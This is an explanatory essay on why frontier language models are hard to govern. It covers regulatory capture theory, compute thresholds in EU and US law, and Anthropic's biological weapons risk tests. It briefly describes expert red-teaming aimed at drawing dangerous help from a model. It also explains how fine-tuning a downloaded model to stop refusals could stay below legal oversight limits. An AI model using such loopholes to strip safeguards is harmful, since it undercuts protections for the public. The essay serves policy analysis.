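# Why language models are hard to govern: limited science, missing tools and regulatory capture

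## What regulators need to know and what regulatory capture is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, computer code and other output by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. For several years governments have been trying to decide what these companies must test, disclose and prevent. This has been hard, partly because the science is limited and a regulator often has no reliable way to establish what a given model can do. The companies that would be regulated also have most of the existing knowledge about the models, and they lobby over the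 rules.

### How developers train a language model

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called its parameters. In the longest phase of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, split into words and fragments of words, through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The software adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across all the text.

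Developers don't specify skills such as chemistry or French in the initial training. The model picks up some chemistry as a by-product, because knowing it helps predict the next line of a chemistry textbook. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. This changes how the model behaves, often a great deal, but it still works by adjusting the same numbers to improve a different score, and no engineer writes a list of what the finished model can do.

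An aircraft manufacturer chooses a range and a payload and builds to them, whereas a frontier developer chooses how much text and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP) to use. From those figures, the developer can forecast the model's average error in predicting text fairly well, but forecasting its skills is much harder. The developer discovers those skills by testing the model during and after training, and testers mostly find what they thought to look for. Even the wording of a test question can distort an estimate of a model's abilities. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of open research problems, lists the difficulty of estimating abilities and the poorly understood effects of scale among 18 basic obstacles to making these systems safe.

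### Three requirements for governing a technology

The same survey lists three things a government would need: enough scientific understanding to gauge what risks a technology could pose, auditing tools that show what risks a particular product does pose, and methods that reduce those risks. For example, a regulator might know from the science that models of a certain kind could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but would need an audit to find out whether the model a company released last week would do so. If it would, somebody has to be able to change or restrict the model in a way that keeps working.

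Anwar and colleagues judged the scientific understanding of language models, the tools for auditing them and the ways of reducing their risks to be underdeveloped. Researchers poorly understood how models reason, or how they learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Auditors could use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Neither could give meaningful assurance of safety outside very narrow contexts. The main way to reduce risk was fine-tuning for safety, but its effects did not reliably carry over to situations unlike those in training.

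That verdict dates from September 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Newer evidence on how far the three requirements are met comes from legal thresholds based on training compute, tests for biological weapons risk, searches for deliberately planted hidden goals, and the work of outside evaluators.

Anwar and colleagues think governments have to develop and assess proposals for regulation before the science is ready, because law has tended to move more slowly than AI, though they note that some scholars see the weak science as a reason not to rush. They suggest rules with risk thresholds that change as evidence comes in, and public funding for the missing research. They also note that governance can substitute for technical fixes, because a government can forbid a use of a model when nobody knows how to make that use safe. But the government would still have to decide when a prohibition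 should apply, and deciding that sensibly takes some of the same missing knowledge.

### Who knows what, and when

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows far more than the other. A frontier developer has its training data, internal test results, records of how customers use its products, and unreleased models. A regulator has what the company publishes and whatever the law lets it demand. Drug regulators also know less about drugs than the companies that make them, but they can order a clinical trial and trust the method. Neither developers nor regulators understand language models well, so an agency that obtained all of a developer's files would still lack a dependable way to judge safety from them.

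Anwar and colleagues observe that regulators may lack the money and expertise to enforce new laws, as happened with data protection, while AI companies offer very large pay packages to the people a regulator would want to hire. Governments can contract the work out to private auditors, but those auditors may have financial ties to the industry, and using them may bypass the safeguards that public bodies have against undue influence.

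Timing is also a problem for regulators. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, to AI. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers have built around the technology, and changing it is expensive. Writers on AI policy describe a closely related "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts now may pick the wrong measure, and one that waits may face harm unprepared.

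*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article, argues that legislatures should mostly avoid passing laws specifically for new technologies. Lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need, so early statutes tend to lock in bad guesses. Agencies then struggle to revise those guesses because rule-making has become so slow and exposed to lawsuits. Large firms also shape the statutes and end up in a stronger position. On this view, general law on fraud, injury and contract already covers most of what new technologies do, and judges can extend it case by case.

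This argument is serious, and it is strongest for harms that resemble familiar ones, such as a chatbot defaming somebody. It is weaker when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards. A plaintiff must also be able to show what went wrong inside the product, so information asymmetry is a problem for lawsuits too. In California, a dispute arose over how much evidence a legislature should want before it acts.

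### Regulatory capture

Dickinson's worry about large firms is an old one, and discussions of it usually start with *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, attacked the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article is now often associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase doesn't appear in it.

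Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He thought control over entry usually serves an industry better than cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy. In one of his examples, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. The limit was 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station.

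Stigler argues that democracies tolerate regulatory capture because paying attention to regulation takes people time and effort. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each.

| | Number | Stake of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5 | −$200 million | −$1 billion |
| Members of the public | 100 million | +$20 | +$2 billion |

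Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $200 million and give each of 100 million people $20, for a net gain of $1 billion. A campaign that made the rule ten percentage points more likely to fail would be worth $20 million to each firm, enough to hire many lobbyists. A campaign that made it ten points more likely to pass would be worth $2 to each member of the public. Reading the bill would take an evening, and one person's letter would change the odds by far less than ten points. The public's combined stake in those ten points is $200 million, twice that of the five firms together, but nobody can collect it to fund a campaign. If the rule passes, each person gets the $20 whether or not they contributed, so only the firms have a reason to fight.

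The example leaves out people who organise on the public's behalf. The political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted that rules with concentrated costs and scattered benefits would be at high risk of capture unless someone advocated for the public, and he was fairly hopeful that environmental groups would. The example also assumes that everyone knows the $20 figure. With language models, the size of the public benefit is disputed, and the five firms hold much of the evidence that would settle the dispute.

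Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, thinks Wilson was too hopeful, and her reason applies to any technical subject. American agencies must by law consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule, and they have no filter comparable to the courts' limits on the length of briefs. A well-funded party can therefore send in letters, data, technical objections and threats of litigation until poorer groups drop out and the agency hears from only one side. Wagner calls this information capture. It can succeed even against officials who are determined to resist it, and it can happen without anyone planning it, because the legal process rewards submitting too much information. Her main case is environmental regulation, where many rules attract little notice. A search covering twenty years found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15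 per cent of ninety standards for toxic air emissions.

Wagner writes mainly about excess information, but she includes secrecy because it also makes it harder for others to find things out. For AI, secrecy may matter more than excess information. Wagner also reports that the legal scholar Steven Croley found little or no support for the hypothesis and expected opposing groups to rebut one-sided submissions, though they can do so only if they have the information to rebut them.

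Industry can also influence regulators without money or paperwork. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crash that began in 2007 because many had come to see the world as bankers did. He says people more readily adopt the views of those they regard as their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. In 2010 a team from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that supervised the bank.

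Kwak calls this cultural capture and concedes that it is nearly impossible to prove, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He repeated the concession two years later in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). In an attempt to make the idea testable, *Cultural capture among regulators*, a later systematic review of 39 works, proposes 33 behavioural indicators that an observer could look for.

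### A test for capture

All this makes capture easy to allege. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists see it nearly everywhere on weak evidence. One often-cited example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railways. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter shows what one man with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission later did.

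They reserve the word for cases where regulation, on paper or in practice, repeatedly bends away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims capture should therefore be able to do three things:

- state what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
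- show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Suppose the legislature in the invented example drops the rule. The rule serves the public interest because it has a net gain of $1 billion, so dropping it departs from that interest. Most accusations would fail to establish the third condition. The five firms lobbied, but the legislature may have run out of time or sincerely doubted the $20 figure. Neither the firms' gain nor their motive is proof by itself.

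This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. It excludes much of what Kwak describes, as well as the unplanned version of Wagner's information capture, since nobody intended it. Those processes may still harm the public, but "influence" is a safer word for them. The first condition is also hard to apply. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests identifying the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency with a settled mandate, but it helps much less when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all, as it often has been with AI.

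Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose the five firms win an exemption that cuts the public's gain to $12 per person and the firms' costs to $150 million each. The rule still produces $1.2 billion in benefits for $750 million in costs, so the public is better off with it than without it. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and suspect it is common. If the exemption instead cut the gain to $5 per person and the costs to $120 million per firm, the rule would cost $100 million more than it gave, and capture would be strong. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter argue that Stigler's view, in which incumbents always win and the public always loses, has become hard to reconcile with how agencies behave. Researchers have begun to gather evidence on the AI industry's influence.

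### Rules too weak and rules too strict

People use "regulatory capture" to describe two opposite results. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the industry gets rules that are too weak to constrain it, or strong rules that nobody enforces. Carpenter and Moss also include some uses of preemption, in which federal rules override state rules. Around 2000, for example, federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. In entry-barrier capture, Stigler's main concern, strict rules keep rivals out.

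The five firms could want either. Suppose the $200 million pays for a testing programme that every developer must run, whatever its size, so a start-up with $50 million cannot enter the market. If start-ups would otherwise have taken $300 million in profit from each of the five firms, the rule leaves each firm $100 million better off, and the five may well support it. The public still gets the safety benefit but loses some competition.

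A rule can burden small firms more than large ones without any regulatory capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), an account of the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, gives the examples of American drug approval and the bank safety rules of 2010. Both may do good on balance, but both impose costs that large firms can bear far more easily than small ones. So a burden on small developers is weak evidence that large developers shaped an AI law to benefit themselves. It would help to know whether the large developers asked for the burdensome parts, and whether a lighter rule for small firms would have protected the public equally well.

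Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture accounts for most of the plausible cases of recent decades. Firms of every size can unite to demand fewer rules, whereas entry barriers divide them. The two kinds of capture also call for different remedies. Repealing a rule that shuts out rivals lets them compete, but repealing a rule that the industry has already weakened gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. In that case, the public would need a stronger rule.

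## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators who want to regulate only the most dangerous language models have no accepted way to measure danger. Those in Europe and three American states use training compute instead, because they can count it. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents.

| Law | Limit (operations) | Status |
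|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Governor signed the amended version in March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American limits are ten times the European limit of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). European law presumes that a model above its limit has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. It also lets the European Commission give the same designation to a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The state's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI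 Safety Law* (2026) describes the same revenue test in New York and Illinois.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute starts with scaling laws, the regularities that let developers forecast a model's prediction error. More compute has usually meant a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds some practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute while planning the run, and would typically know one to three weeks before the main phase starts that a model will cross the limit. An outsider can check the estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit doesn't affect small companies.

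*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that large computing clusters are detectable and that only a few suppliers make the chips. But hiding a training run may be easier than this suggests. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators obtain records from cloud companies, and they doubted that anyone could check thoroughly without new laws or international agreements.

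### How to calculate it

For most language models, a good estimate of training compute takes one line:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does for each parameter on each token. It needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

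Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the European limit but well under the American one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its model DeepSeek-V3. For any one token, V3 uses only some of its parameters, so N is the number in use, 37 billion:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

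DeepSeek therefore used a third of the European limit, and less than a tenth of the compute Meta used, to train a model that was very strong for its time. It then used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which the institute believes took more than 10^25 operations to train. R1's total would have reached 10^25 only if turning V3 into R1 had taken about twice as much compute as training V3.

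A regulator can check a developer's figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran for 70 days at an average of 40 per cent of that speed, they performed about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations, because a large gap between them would be a reason to investigate.

These calculations are easy only with the right inputs, which outsiders often don't have. In June 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25. Only nine of its estimates were high-precision, and none of those were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI estimated many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tried on models with known compute. It gave no number for eight models and could not rule out that another 22 belonged on the list.

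Public estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American limit. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10^26, which is above it. The public has to rely on such estimates, although a regulator can ask OpenAI for the actual figure.

### How compute and ability come apart

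Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Nobody knows the rate very well. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Its later review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain every year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the yearly gain might be sixtyfold.

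The rate determines how long a fixed limit stays useful. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table shows how long until a developer could get the same ability with 10^25 operations.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Basis | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3 years 4 months |
| 2.8× | Halving every eight months | 2 years 3 months |
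| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers often don't know how much compute a developer used. The Epoch AI review says that one of its author's earlier estimates could be as much as nine times too fast. Still, even the slowest rate in the table would make a fixed limit obsolete as a measure of ability within a few years.

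Distillation is a quicker way to save compute. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model gets much of the benefit of the larger one's training. In an early example, researchers distilled the language model BERT into DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute. A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, but if the larger model belongs to a rival, the developer may not know that number, and neither will the regulator unless the rival has reported it. Companies that are short of chips have a strong incentive to distil. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

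Compute used in reinforcement learning, the later phase of training that rewards good answers, counts towards the legal total but doesn't improve ability at the same rate as compute in the initial training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on this later phase. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have placed the less capable one higher. What to count is also unclear, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating trial answers, which looks the same as ordinary use of the model. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of what counts will encourage developers to design training methods around it.

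Developers and customers can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute when it answers. They can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 per token. A hundred answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 7.4 × 10^16, and none of this counts as training. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model below the limit perform as well as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". Lawmakers could count this compute towards the limit, but then a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it.

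Ord also points out that extra compute eventually stops helping. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it well without much more research. This offers some protection, though it seems to be weakening. Reinforcement learning has made newer models better at using extra compute, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains, and a malicious user could apply reinforcement learning to a freely downloadable model. The price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has also fallen, by an estimated factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

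Finally, other people can modify a model once they have its parameters. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's guidelines give a company that modifies a systemic-risk model the duties of its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek used about that much compute for all of V3's training. The EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification had passed this limit. Someone could therefore fine-tune a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests and stay far below the limit.

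### Too many models over the limit

All of these problems let capable models stay under a limit. A fixed limit also has the opposite problem, because more models exceed it as developers buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

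GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A little over two years later there were 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the American threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still counted only a handful. Outsiders can't easily tell whether growth has been slower than projected or developers have disclosed less.

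The European numbers matter because officials have to examine the models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to study dozens of models closely. Some of the models above the limit are also old, and developers have long since surpassed them.

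The compute limit should fall as training becomes more efficient if its purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise as training runs grow if its purpose is to find the few most advanced models. The AI Act does not make clear which purpose its limit serves. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a rising limit, but a terrorist could presumably still use a model that was the most advanced two years ago.

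### Is a rough filter good enough?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that these problems make fixed limits shortsighted. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number in a statute will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on the essay, recommends limits that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other ways of selecting models. Cohere has a stake in how governments regulate AI, but DeepSeek's results support Hooker's argument regardless of that interest.

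Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the related complaint that thresholds undermine themselves, because developers can avoid scrutiny by training more efficiently and so have a reason to do it. This is probably true for a company just above the threshold. The effect must be small for other developers, because compute is so expensive that they already want to use less of it.

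In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as only a first filter. The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do then determine how much regulation they need. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because a regulator can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones that took the most compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first.

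This is a good answer to the complaint that the limit catches harmless models, because a filter can tolerate some false alarms if a later test clears them. It works less well for dangerous models below the limit, which nobody examines again unless the law provides another way to include them. The EU does this by letting the Commission designate a model. The American definitions depend on the compute figure, so they would not cover a model like R1, however capable it was. Transformer's claim about the leading models has also become harder to defend since GPT-5. For now the filter still seems worth having, since it imposes little burden and catches many of the most capable models, but it should not be the only way to bring a model under the law.

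### The Commission's unfinished revision

Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the limit when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the limit and giving developers a procedure to rebut the presumption.

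Erben and colleagues recommended a limit of 10^26 the same year. They thought the existing limit would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and they wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed reviewing the limit twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

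A threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations would exempt both of the Mistral models on Epoch AI's list. That would suit the French government, since Mistral is the leading French developer, but under Carpenter and Moss's test it would not be good evidence of regulatory capture, because outside experts recommended the same number for other reasons.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change. The official text of 27 July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, still set the threshold at 10^25.

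### Other ways to decide whom to regulate

Regulators could keep counting compute but correct for efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" highly promising. This measure multiplies the actual compute by the gain from better methods. If DeepSeek's methods were ten times as efficient as some agreed baseline, V3 would count as 3.3 × 10^25 operations and exceed the European threshold. But regulators would have to settle on a multiplier, and published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2-fold to 60-fold.

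The American revenue test is simpler. It spares start-ups the heavier duties, which reduces the risk that the rules will protect large companies from competition. However, it applies only to developers that have already crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it doesn't cover efficient models trained with less compute. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue yet would also avoid the heavier duties, however capable its models were.

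Entity-based regulation attaches the duties to the company instead of the model. A law could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research, and require it to manage the risks of everything it builds, including experiments and unreleased models. This would deal with the GPT-5 problem, because OpenAI's final training run shrank but Epoch AI puts its projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. But the law would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model, and anyone who modifies a downloaded one. A large company might also try to move its research into subsidiaries, so the law would have to count the spending of a company and its subsidiaries together.

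CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Joint Research Centre, which proposes measuring systemic risk by the number of people who use a model. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as the spread of false information. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

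The most direct approach is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Frontier developers already have such thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI, for example, classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology. However, a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, whereas its training compute is known before training starts. Testing also takes far more work than calculating compute, and at present the developer usually runs the test and decides what the result means.

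## Tests for biological weapons risk

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its staff had tested whether the model could help a person with modest training make a biological weapon, and could not rule it out. Anthropic published most of the numbers behind the decision, so outsiders can see how a developer uses test scores to decide on safeguards.

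### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for catastrophic risks, requires stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold at issue in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to the system card for Opus 4, the report published alongside the model, Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. A model over the threshold needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

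*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that a model also needs these protections if Anthropic has not established that it is far enough below the threshold. Most of the company's tests were therefore designed to rule out danger. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks some ability, but a high score only means that the test has not ruled danger out.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
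|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for human experts | Above the line |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Under 50% rules danger out, over 80% suggests it | 83% and 72% |
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |

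These results conflict. Opus 4 was over the upper line on one of the long tasks and in the undecided zone on the other, but it was on the safe side on the 33 questions and in the planning trial.

### Question sets and expert testers

Question sets cost little to run, and a developer can use the same one on every new model. They stop being useful once they are saturated, meaning that models score so well that a higher score provides little new information. The virology set was saturated before Opus 4 existed. Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the human experts on it, and Anthropic had decided that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3 protections. The set of 33 questions had a different problem. Opus 4 scored slightly worse on it than two older and generally weaker models, which had both beaten the experts on 18 questions, and Anthropic put little trust in the scores because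 people had graded the answers by hand.

Even a reliable set of test questions mostly measures knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether such tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs at all. A person who can look up the right answer may still fail at the lab work, and may not know which question to ask.

Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model, can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days red-teaming the model. They reported that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic set no pass mark and instead asked the experts whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would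 meaningfully increase the risk, a question that other experts might have answered differently.

### The planning trial

The threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. The trial with human participants comes closer to measuring this. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

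The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic divides one by the other to get its uplift figure:

63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Its own figure is 2.53, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, gave an uplift of 1.70, and Sonnet 3.7 gave 1.53 in an earlier round.

The uplift from Opus 4 was acceptable by Anthropic's own limit of 2.8, but Anthropic called the result too close to rule out the threshold. The small groups were a good reason for caution. Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of 13 points either way. With the true averages at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, or as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Neither extreme is likely, but a trial this size can't reliably show whether a model's uplift is above or below 2.8.

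The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, was also no help because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative upper threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gap was 75.

All participants made critical mistakes, whatever their scores. They also produced only written plans, and Anthropic described trials of this kind as much weaker proxies for the real world, where a person also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. The experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that others overstate it as a barrier.

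### The decision, and what other companies did

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level. The new protections included more than 100 measures to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters. They also included classifiers, separate programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related content in real time. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust these protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

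OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold to give itself time to respond.

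So all three companies acted before they had proof that a model had crossed one of their thresholds, but their published evidence differed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's trial was small and hard to interpret, but its participants were at least the kind of people the threshold describes.

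### A laboratory trial with novices

A better test would put novices in a laboratory. The organisation Active Site ran such a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer after the Opus 4 decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, without the safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials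 to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was whether participants completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
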